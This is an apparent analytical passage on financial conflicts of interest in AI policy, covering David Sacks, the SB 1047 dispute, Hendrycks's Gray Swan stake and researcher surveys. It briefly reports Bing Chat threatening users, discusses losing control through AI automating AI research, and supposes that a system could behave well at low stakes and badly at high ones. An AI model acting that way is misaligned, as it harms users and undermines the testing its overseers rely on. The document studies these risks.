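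An official, unlike an essayist, can act without first persuading the public. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which Sacks had helped to shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by then, most of them about deepfakes or transparency. Sacks's argument that companies need one national standard may be sound, but the order needed only the president's signature to take effect.

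Officials also make many choices they never have to justify, such as whom to meet, which problem to deal with first and which option to leave out of a memo. Suppose an official spends a year speeding up permits for data centres and never gets round to rules for testing dangerous models. Each permit may be sensible, but the official has given no reasoning about the testing rules that anyone could check for mistakes.

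An official may also have to choose between two policies that seem about equally good for the public, one of which would raise the value of the official's own investments. Choosing that one is not an error, but if the official does so in fifty close decisions, the investments have shaped policy even though no decision rested on a bad argument. This is why the law bars officials from decisions in which they have a financial interest, even if they would decide well.

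The chip deal shows how hard it is to judge such conduct afterwards. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated an agreement allowing the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, mostly from Nvidia. Revolving Door Project says he held investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. There was also a policy case for the deal, since it might keep a wealthy ally from buying Chinese technology. An adviser with no shares might have recommended the same deal without giving the public reason to question his motive.

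None of this bears much on whether Sacks is right about extinction. Most of the decisions critics complain about concerned chips, permits and state laws, and an official could make all of them while privately thinking AI was quite dangerous.

### Innovation Council Action

Sacks also has ties to Innovation Council Action, a political group that began work in March 2026, promising to spend $100 million on the midterms in support of Trump's AI agenda. Sacks publicly welcomed it. The White House had reportedly been unhappy that Leading the Future was helping Democrats as well as Republicans. The new group planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI policies and use the scores to decide whom to back. It is a type of nonprofit, often called a dark money group, that does not have to name its donors.

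In November 2026, a company filing in Utah listed Innovation Council's three directors. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, identified two as Mark Woolway, president of Craft Ventures, and Brian Murray, its chief operating officer. The third appears to be a fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. A Craft spokesperson said that the firm was not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

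That may be accurate, and the group has had little influence. The promised $100 million never appeared. A related committee closed without raising or spending any money, and a video the group released in April had 15 views when Transformer checked in June. The group became more active later in the year, when it sponsored a policy event and one of its staff registered as a lobbyist.

The filing is more useful for judging how many independent people agree with Sacks. When he warned that calls for an AI slowdown would lead to regulatory capture, Innovation Council Action, which regularly posts videos of him, repeated the point. Two senior colleagues from Sacks's firm help direct the group, so its agreement adds very little independent support. A member of Congress who didn't know this might count the presidential adviser and the national advocacy group as two separate sources.

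## The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, accused each other of acting for money. They also disagreed about what the bill's wording meant. Readers can check those arguments against the text, which they can't do with predictions about an AI catastrophe, and see how much the accusations added to the debate.

### What the bill required

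Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned (further trained) versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million.

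Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, prepare a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a disaster of similar severity, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

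The state attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that would be up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones, on top of any damages.

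Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported it. It passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Roll Call (2024) quotes his objection that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even for "the most basic functions", whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

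### Two ways of answering Fei-Fei Li

On 6 August, while the bill was still before the Assembly, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it in a Fortune article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024). She predicted that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, devastate open-source software with a compulsory "kill switch", and cripple academic research. She thought small companies and universities would suffer more than the technology giants.

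The article did not mention that Li had founded an AI startup, World Labs, or that a16z had invested in it. The journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely both pointed out the omission. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) accused Li of "parroting" a16z's talking points and noted that the firm had recently backed her company. He also answered some of the claims directly, saying, for example, that the bill applied only to models costing at least $100 million to train.

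Gary Marcus's open letter to Li didn't mention World Labs. Marcus said he was sure Li had argued in good faith, then addressed her claims one at a time. He signed the letter with his own affiliations, including his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, so readers could see that he also had a commercial interest.

### Checking the claims against the bill

Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would also hold the original developer liable, although no developer can predict every use. Marcus replied that developers would not have to, because the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms.

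The bill's final text supports Marcus. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care", and it did not count a harm if the model had merely supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A company would not have been liable if a customer used its model to write abusive emails. But Li was right that the original developer could have been liable for what other people did. If a company never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and someone then used the model to make one, the attorney general could have sued it.

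Li warned that the kill switch would make programmers hesitate to build on open models that somebody might delete. Marcus answered that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown requirement did not apply to an open model once it had left its developer's control. The final text again supports his reading, because it limits the requirement to training and to models, copies and modified versions that the developer controls. It would not have covered a copy on a student's computer.

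Li was writing about an earlier draft, however. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the 3 July version was current at the time and that legislators amended it on 19 and 22 August. Four days before Li's article appeared, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained in a letter to Wiener that the July draft required developers to be able to shut down covered models, including ones they did not control. If the firm read the draft correctly, that was a mistake in the bill. But the firm also acknowledged that the draft exempted modified versions outside the developer's control. A programmer who downloads a model and builds on it has a modified version, so Li's example was wrong even on the firm's reading.

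A better argument that the bill would hurt open models was that developers also had to take reasonable care to keep modified versions of their models from causing critical harm. That is difficult when anyone can download a model and train away its safeguards. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said it was essentially impossible for companies to track such changes, and that compliance would still be "a significant burden" after the amendments. A company like Meta might have kept its most capable models closed, leaving startups and universities with less to build on. The bill's text doesn't establish how often that would have happened.

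Li's claim about small developers was mostly wrong. Marcus observed that companies able to spend $100 million on one training run are not exactly "little tech". In its letter, a16z replied that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million, and that the July draft covered fine-tuning whatever it cost. But the draft covered fine-tuning only if it used more than 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a16z could name only three existing models whose training had probably used that much. A startup that adapted an open model to answer customers' questions would have used a tiny fraction of that amount. The final bill added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which Wiener presented as a response to the open-source community's concerns, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024).

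The firm also predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups, because the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. The firm overlooked the bill's cost condition. If the price of computing halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million, and the bill would no longer cover it.

Li wrote that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI", but conceded in the same article that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. They would have crossed it only if universities had received far more money for computing. Li wanted more public investment in AI but didn't mention that the bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The state would still have had to fund the cluster.

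Li was right that the bill did not deal with bias or deepfakes. That was a choice about its scope, and Newsom signed separate bills on deepfakes that September. Marcus was also right that Li offered no alternative for preventing mass casualties. She only invited Wiener to work with her on better legislation.

### What the missing disclosure changes

Marcus's corrections would be just as valid if Li had never founded a company. A reader who knew only about a16z's investment could not have told that the kill-switch claim was wrong and the deepfake claim was right.

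The disclosure matters more because of how politicians used the article. Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that they and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, sided with Li. In *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (Jacobin, 2024), excerpted in Astral Codex Ten, Lovely writes that the members' letter and Pelosi's statement both cited the article without mentioning World Labs. Li's interests were relevant because Pelosi appealed to Li's authority, describing Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher".

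A legislator who thought Li was a disinterested expert might have raised the probability of one of her forecasts from 0.5 to 0.8. If the legislator had known about World Labs and thought there was a one-in-four chance that Li would have said the same thing regardless, the probability would have risen only to roughly 0.68, by the earlier calculation. The forecast would still have counted in the opponents' favour, though by less.

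One in four may be too high, because it is unclear how much Li stood to gain. Fortune (2024) reported that World Labs had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. A single training run large enough for the bill to cover would have cost more than 40% of that, so the bill might never have applied to the company. Li could have wanted to please her investor a16z, which was campaigning against the bill, but nobody has produced evidence of this. Self-selection is also possible, since a scientist who worries about heavy regulation may be more inclined to start a company and to get along with a16z.

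The tie also affects how many independent sources a legislator should count. Someone who heard about the kill switch from a16z and then from a famous Stanford professor might have thought that the two had separately found the same problem in the bill. Lovely's word "parroting" implies that Li copied the point. The similarity fits that explanation, but a16z and Li could also have independently misread the same clause in the same way.

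On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead work on new safeguards, along with Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Supporters of the bill pointed to Li's startup. Li responded that it would be odd to design safeguards without the people building AI, and that if startup founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of Big Tech, who had long had the most say (White and Korte, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, Politico, 2024).

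This is a good argument against excluding founders from policy discussions, but it doesn't justify leaving readers of the Fortune article unaware that its author was a founder.

Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, doubted that anything meaningful would come of a group of experts led by the bill's critics. The state released the group's report in June 2025, and the legislature later passed another AI safety bill, SB 53, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports.

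### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Opponents of SB 1047 also accused one of its supporters, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored and helped draft the bill. In July 2024 he was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, a new company selling tools that test AI models for safety problems. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) argued that Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply the data that the bill's audits would require.

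Hendrycks replied that he was only an adviser and had no part in any auditing work. Pirate Wires, the site that published the accusation, answered that Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". It also argued that a large accounting firm might do the audit but would need data from a tool like Gray Swan's.

The text of the bill supports part of this. It would have required developers to hire auditors and to describe and carry out detailed safety tests, so they might well have bought testing tools. Such sales would have been a more direct reward than any that critics identified for Li, whose company might never have had to comply with the bill.

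On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on the bill and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. That did not rule out selling testing tools to companies subject to the bill's other requirements. Hendrycks also challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own holdings.

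His decision is strong evidence against the specific charge that he supported the bill to make money from Gray Swan, since he could no longer profit from it that way. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement of May 2023 more than a year before Gray Swan's public launch, so his concern about AI did not begin with the company.

Giving up the stake is weaker evidence about his other interests. His center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, and its standing depends on people taking AI risk seriously. Giving up the stake also doesn't show that the bill was good, because whether compulsory audits would have prevented a disaster or wasted time didn't depend on who sold the tools.

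How much the gesture reveals about motive also depends on how much money Hendrycks gave up, which supporters exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten first credited him with giving away about $20 million in shares, then explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million was equity in Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he was advising xAI for $1 a year and Scale AI for $12, with no equity in either.

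Hendrycks's challenge to the venture capitalists to sell their AI stakes was less fair than it sounds, because he could give up one holding and keep his job, while a16z managed other people's money in nearly 100 AI companies and would have had to abandon much of its business. A refusal is also no better evidence of motive than a political donation, since a sincere opponent of the bill would have refused too.

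### Opponents with open interests

Near the beginning of its August letter to Wiener, a16z stated that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and was a leading investor in AI startups and open-source developers. It then set out seven objections, citing sections of the bill, so readers could take account of its financial interest and still check the arguments. Several of the problems it described are absent from the bill's final text.

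| What a16z said about the July draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Company officers had to certify risks under penalty of perjury | An officer signs a statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury |
| The shutdown requirement covered models outside the developer's control | It covers only models the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning could make a model covered whatever it cost | Fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
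| "Reasonable assurance" of safety was vague | Developers must take "reasonable care", and the bill lists what courts should consider |
| Competitors could obtain safety reports through public records requests | Safety plans and audit reports are exempt from such requests |

Anthropic had also asked for extensive changes, so a16z was not solely responsible for the amendments. Still, a legislative aide who dismissed a16z's letter because of who sent it would have missed objections to several provisions that the legislature later changed, including a possible criminal penalty.

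Other objections were weak. The firm argued that every model would need a kill switch because developers could not know before training whether the bill would cover it. But coverage depended on how much computing power they used and what it cost when training started, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing usually knows both. According to Lovely, a16z also told the public that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm". He quotes the draft's statement that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The firm quotes the same words in its letter, so it knew about them by 2 August.

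Astral Codex Ten proposes share prices as another check. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill about a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors expected the bill to reduce the value of AI companies by 9%, those companies' shares should have risen by about 3% when Newsom vetoed it. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq.

This suggests that investors did not expect the bill to devastate the industry. It also makes greed a less convincing explanation for why companies such as Google opposed the bill, since they apparently had little to lose. A single day's prices are weak evidence, though, and most of a16z's startups have no public share price.

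Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, was another prominent opponent. "There are sensible proposals for AI regulations," he told Fortune (2024), but he did not think SB 1047 was one of them. In July he made a surprise appearance at a Y Combinator event to criticize the bill to startup founders. Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, and he had joined Amazon's board that April. Amazon belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

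These ties were public, and they are a reason to be cautious about Ng's predictions about startups. They don't help evaluate his main argument, that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. Astral Codex Ten replies that al-Qaeda would be unlikely to comply with California's rules on AI use if it adapted a general-purpose model for terrorism. That is a serious objection for the worst harms, but not for ordinary ones, where the user is a company and courts can enforce the rules against it.

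### Five authors and a vague disclaimer

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a case similar to that of Li's article. A 2024 policy article called for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily, and five of its seventeen authors were found to have undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies: Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

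In October 2024 a note was added to the policy article, stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues rightly object that this still doesn't disclose the conflicts. A reader can't tell from the note which authors have ties, or whether the policies under discussion would affect the companies.

Casper and colleagues also call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies a purpose, but their evidence shows only that the ties were omitted. Academics often list only their university, and Hagendorff and Meding found that machine learning papers rarely carry conflict-of-interest statements. The other twelve authors signed the same recommendations, and Casper and colleagues identified no such affiliations for them. Because all seventeen signed a joint text, the twelve cannot be counted as independent opinions,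 but their agreement makes it harder to attribute the article to five people's investments.

The stronger criticism of the policy article would apply no matter who wrote it. Casper and colleagues argue that if governments wait for strong evidence, companies can delay regulation by keeping the evidence to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Rules requiring companies to report such incidents would produce the evidence the article called for.

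### Disclosing a tie without dismissing the argument

The case for disclosure holds even if Li and the others were sincere. Readers cannot check everything, and knowing about a tie helps them decide what to check first. A Fortune reader who knew about World Labs might have looked up the shutdown clause before repeating what Li said about it. Disclosure also helps the author, because a tie that critics discover later looks like a secret even if nobody meant to hide it.

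Disclosure takes very little space. Fortune's report on the veto mentioned World Labs and the money it had raised in a single clause, and the magazine could have done the same under Li's article. A useful note would name the company, describe the author's role and identify any major investor that was campaigning on the same issue. Supporters of the bill should meet the same standard. An article by Hendrycks in early July would have needed a sentence about Gray Swan, and Lovely's readers might have wanted to know that he is an effective altruist, as Astral Codex Ten mentions.

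Disclosure of ties varied during the dispute. *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom to veto the bill and had 228 signatures, listed Stoica first and gave only his post at the University of California, Berkeley, although many others signed as founders or chief executives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disclosed his ties to OpenAI before arguing for the bill (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*). OpenAI opposed the bill, so the disclosure probably made his argument more persuasive.

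The Guardian reported that Pelosi's husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, based on the disclosures that members of Congress must make about their families' investments. The figures don't show why Pelosi opposed the bill. She also had a political reason to oppose it, since Wiener was a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

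Disclosure may not be enough for people with the power to make decisions. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board to approve regulations under the law and barred anyone with a financial interest in a company the board regulated from serving on it. One seat was reserved for a member of the AI industry, who would have had to come from a company too small for the rules to cover or sell their shares first. Li could still have published articles against the law, but she could not have sat on the board if World Labs had grown large enough to train a covered model.

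## Do researchers' employers predict their views?

Li, Andreessen and LeCun are only three people, and any one person's opinion can have many causes, so surveys offer a broader test. If pay from AI companies made people skeptical about catastrophic risk, researchers at companies should on average be more skeptical than researchers at universities. Some surveys have found this, but most of the differences are small, and a few surveys have found university researchers to be more skeptical.

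### What 4,260 researchers worried about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of the number invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government.

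Company researchers agreed more often than other researchers that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is the survey result that best fits the accusation. But the question didn't specify which risks, so someone could agree because they think people worry too much about losing their jobs. Similar proportions in each sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

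The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Hype was the main worry of 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers. This could be a form of risk skepticism, since people who think AI is overhyped may also think its dangers are exaggerated. But it is an awkward opinion for an AI company's employee, because the company benefits when customers and investors believe the hype. Company researchers were also slightly more likely to name job losses (9%, compared with 7% of university researchers), which their employers would not want them to emphasise.

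Only about 3% of respondents named existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers into categories, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure was consistent between academia and industry. If pay drove skepticism, the figure should have been lower in industry. But the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. Probably only about 850 of the 3,718 written answers came from outside universities, so company researchers could have been a third less likely to name existential risk without the gap being distinguishable from chance.

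The 3% figure also doesn't mean that the other 97% were AI risk skeptics. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might still name misinformation, which is already happening. Field cites an earlier survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey asked researchers to forecast things they had no special ability to forecast, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The first objection is a good one, and readers can judge it by looking at the questions. The second is a small accusation of motive, and adds little once the questions are public.

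Researchers' main worries about AI varied more with their opinions of the technology than with where they worked. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, was inevitable. Of these, 2% named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who disagreed. This eight-point gap is more than twice the gap between researchers at companies and those at universities. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or the problem of controlling AI (5% did, compared with 1% of those who disagreed).

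When asked whether companies should need a creator's explicit permission before training models on text or images, 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said yes, a difference that could be due to chance. Such a rule would directly cost AI companies money, so if pay strongly shaped researchers' opinions, the gap should have been larger.

Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. More than three-quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations, so a researcher can agree with LeCun and Andreessen on this without having a job at Meta or a stake in a startup. A majority also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, which may be one reason they favoured open models.

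### A gap that could be chance

Field surveyed far fewer people but asked them about catastrophic risk directly. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field published the average for each group. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
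| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

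Industry respondents were more skeptical than academics on the top three statements and less skeptical on the bottom three. They were the least likely of any group to agree that safety work wastes time, although a company that wants to release products quickly would presumably prefer its staff to believe this.

None of these differences between industry and academia means much, because very few people from industry took part. Field had 111 respondents but did not publish the number in each group. We can infer the numbers from the published averages, because an average of whole-number answers can take only certain values, which depend on the size of the group. With 14 respondents, for example, answers adding up to 50 give an average of 3.57. All the industry averages fit a group of 14, and the academic averages fit a group of 55. Field's percentages for each occupation also fit 14 people in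 industry. These group sizes are still an inference, but if they are wrong, the match is an odd coincidence.

On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, industry and academia differed by 0.30 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers varied, was 1.19. The standard error of the gap, roughly the amount by which chance alone would typically shift it, is therefore

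1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36.

The gap is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to 1.0, so these answers are compatible with academics being somewhat more skeptical than industry researchers, or with industry researchers being a full point more skeptical than academics. Field would have needed about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 0.30.

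The 1.70-point gap between academics and safety researchers is too large to attribute to chance, even though the averages suggest that only seven safety researchers answered. Working in AI safety therefore strongly predicted respondents' opinions in this survey. Andreessen would say that safety researchers worry about AI because they are paid to. Self-selection is at least as good an explanation, especially since most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship programme, which also funded Field's survey.

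Field suspects that skeptics haven't read much about AI safety. Respondents who were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

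### Trust in companies

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts had spoken or published at AI conferences, and 12% of those Pew tried to reach responded. About 670 worked at universities and 210 at private companies.

| Opinion | Universities | Companies |
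|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States over 20 years will be positive | 55% | 63% |
| AI's effect on the United States over 20 years will be negative | 17% | 10% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |

Company experts were more optimistic on every row. The differences in the first three rows are modest, but larger than chance would usually produce. But those rows concern AI in general, and many people who expect AI to be good for the country also think it carries some risk of disaster. The center did ask how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans, and 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely, but it did not publish those answers by sector.

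The last row shows by far the largest difference. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, found no similar divide over whether the government could regulate AI effectively, so company experts' greater trust was specific to companies. One would expect this if employment affected opinions. It matters to the debate about risk because several of LeCun's and Andreessen's arguments assume that developers will be careful.

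This result could also arise if company experts knew more about how companies behave, or if people who distrust companies avoided working for them. Even so, 39% of the company experts had little or no confidence in companies, which is hard to explain if employees repeat their employers' views.

### Inside the leading laboratories

In these surveys, "company" can include a bank that uses AI to detect fraud as well as a laboratory trying to build superintelligence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a closer look at the laboratories. It reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of the leading AI companies, defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

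The interviews were about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research, with each generation designing a better one. This is one of the main ways people fear losing control of AI. Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more skeptical than laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

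The accusation predicts the opposite. If working for a leading AI company made people dismiss the danger, its researchers should have been the ones to doubt that AI could advance beyond its makers' control. They may have found this easier to believe because they had seen unreleased models, or because people who expect explosive progress want to work where they think it will happen.

Money could also explain it. A laboratory that needs to raise billions of dollars does better if investors think its next model could start an explosion of progress. A tie to such a laboratory may therefore encourage belief in explosive growth but discourage belief in a resulting catastrophe, though both are part of the case for danger.

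The sample is too small and unusual to settle any of this. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Some of those contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which probably brought in more people worried about AI than a random sample would.

### What an average can hide

These results count against the idea that being paid by an AI company generally makes researchers skeptical about catastrophe. They don't rule out a strong effect on a small number of people.

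Suppose 15% of company respondents work for firms that would lose heavily from strict AI rules, and that this makes them 20 percentage points more likely to call catastrophic risk overstated. If the other 85% are unaffected, company respondents as a whole would be only 3 points more likely to say so. In a sample the size of Pew Research Center's, chance could easily produce a gap that large. Opposite effects could also cancel out, since some companies gain from talk of danger and others lose from it.

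None of these surveys reported what respondents owned. A university professor may have shares in Nvidia or a consulting contract with Google, and an engineer at a small software company may have neither. Investors and founders, whose ties are usually the largest, would make up only a small part of any sample of people who write AI papers. The surveys are therefore fairly informative about someone like LeCun during his years at Meta, but much less so about Andreessen.

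Low response rates add to the uncertainty, since people with strong opinions may be more willing to answer and company employees may worry about speaking without permission. Opinions may also have changed since 2024, as AI agents became much more capable. The most useful study would survey the same researchers repeatedly as they moved between jobs, and record their shareholdings, to see whether their opinions changed after their financial interests did.

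The anonymity of these studies makes it less likely that many company skeptics are insincere, though it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Field collected no personal information, and Field and colleagues removed names from their interviews, so a frightened employee who sounded calm in public could have answered honestly. If many company skeptics were insincere, the studies should have found more alarm in industry than people hear in public. The interviews may have found this, but the industry respondents in Field's survey answered much as the academics did.

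### Skeptics without a company to protect

Several well-known skeptics have no tie comparable to LeCun's or Andreessen's. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, where Sayash Kapoor was his doctoral student. Kapoor once worked at Facebook but left long before he became known for his views on AI. Melanie Mitchell studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, a research institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington.

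These four people have interests of their own. All four have written books that question the claims people make for AI, and their reputations would suffer if AI turned out to be as powerful as the most worried researchers think. Universities and research institutes also accept money from technology companies. But none of the four would lose a founder's stake or a billion-dollar fund if governments restricted AI.

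In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. LeCun makes a similar point about how slowly new technologies pay off. Like him, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose efforts to keep powerful models in a few hands. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse.

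Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason from LeCun for not expecting a takeover. He relies on engineers to give machines safe goals, while they rely more on the people and organisations that use the machines. They argue that nobody would trust an AI system with important decisions until it had proved reliable at less important ones, so a system that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maker would fail before it could do much damage.

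That argument can be challenged without reference to anyone's funding. It depends on organisations testing systems patiently and keeping control of them in the meantime. The Hugging Face incident suggests that testing can itself be dangerous. A system might also behave well while the stakes are low and badly when they are high.

Mitchell and LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Mitchell doubts that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still lack the common sense to understand what they want. Russell would answer that a machine could understand what people want and still have no reason to care, just as a swindler understands the victim. LeCun's position doesn't depend on Mitchell's argument, since he thinks machines will eventually surpass people and that engineers can make them obedient.

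Bender's politics are the furthest from LeCun's. She shares his view that people mistake fluent language for intelligence, and in a 2021 paper she and her co-authors compared language models to parrots that string words together without knowing what they mean. But she regards talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that companies are already causing, and wants much stricter control of those companies. Some of her co-authors worked at Google, which asked them to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Google evidently did not welcome that kind of skepticism, even though it would have made the company's models look less dangerous.

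LeCun's doubts about language models had even wider support. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Few of them could have had a financial stake in LeCun's alternative.

People can therefore doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without being paid by the industry. This doesn't show that LeCun or Andreessen would doubt it without their ties, since an investor's skepticism can have a different cause from Bender's. Skeptics without industry ties are more useful as alternative sources, because a reader who distrusts Andreessen can find nearly all of the case for skepticism in Narayanan and Kapoor.

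Their agreement also shouldn't count as four separate confirmations, because they know each other's work and some of their reasons for thinking extinction is unlikely are hard to reconcile. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be as important as electricity, while Bender thinks much of what companies sell as AI is a con.

### Company leaders who warn

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei lead major AI laboratories and have large ties to the industry, but they are not AI risk skeptics. All three signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. If they spoke only to serve their companies' interests, it is not obvious why they would tell customers and governments that AI might cause human extinction.

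LeCun and others reply that such warnings are advertising or lobbying. This is plausible up to a point, since people give up nothing by signing a statement. Elon Musk's case is more suspicious. In March 2023, the month he registered xAI as a company, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

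But some of the warnings predate the products they are said to promote. Musk has called AI dangerous since 2014. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, when the company was a year old and had no products. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A desire to sell chatbots can't have produced these opinions, though it may help explain why company leaders kept repeating them after their companies released chatbots.

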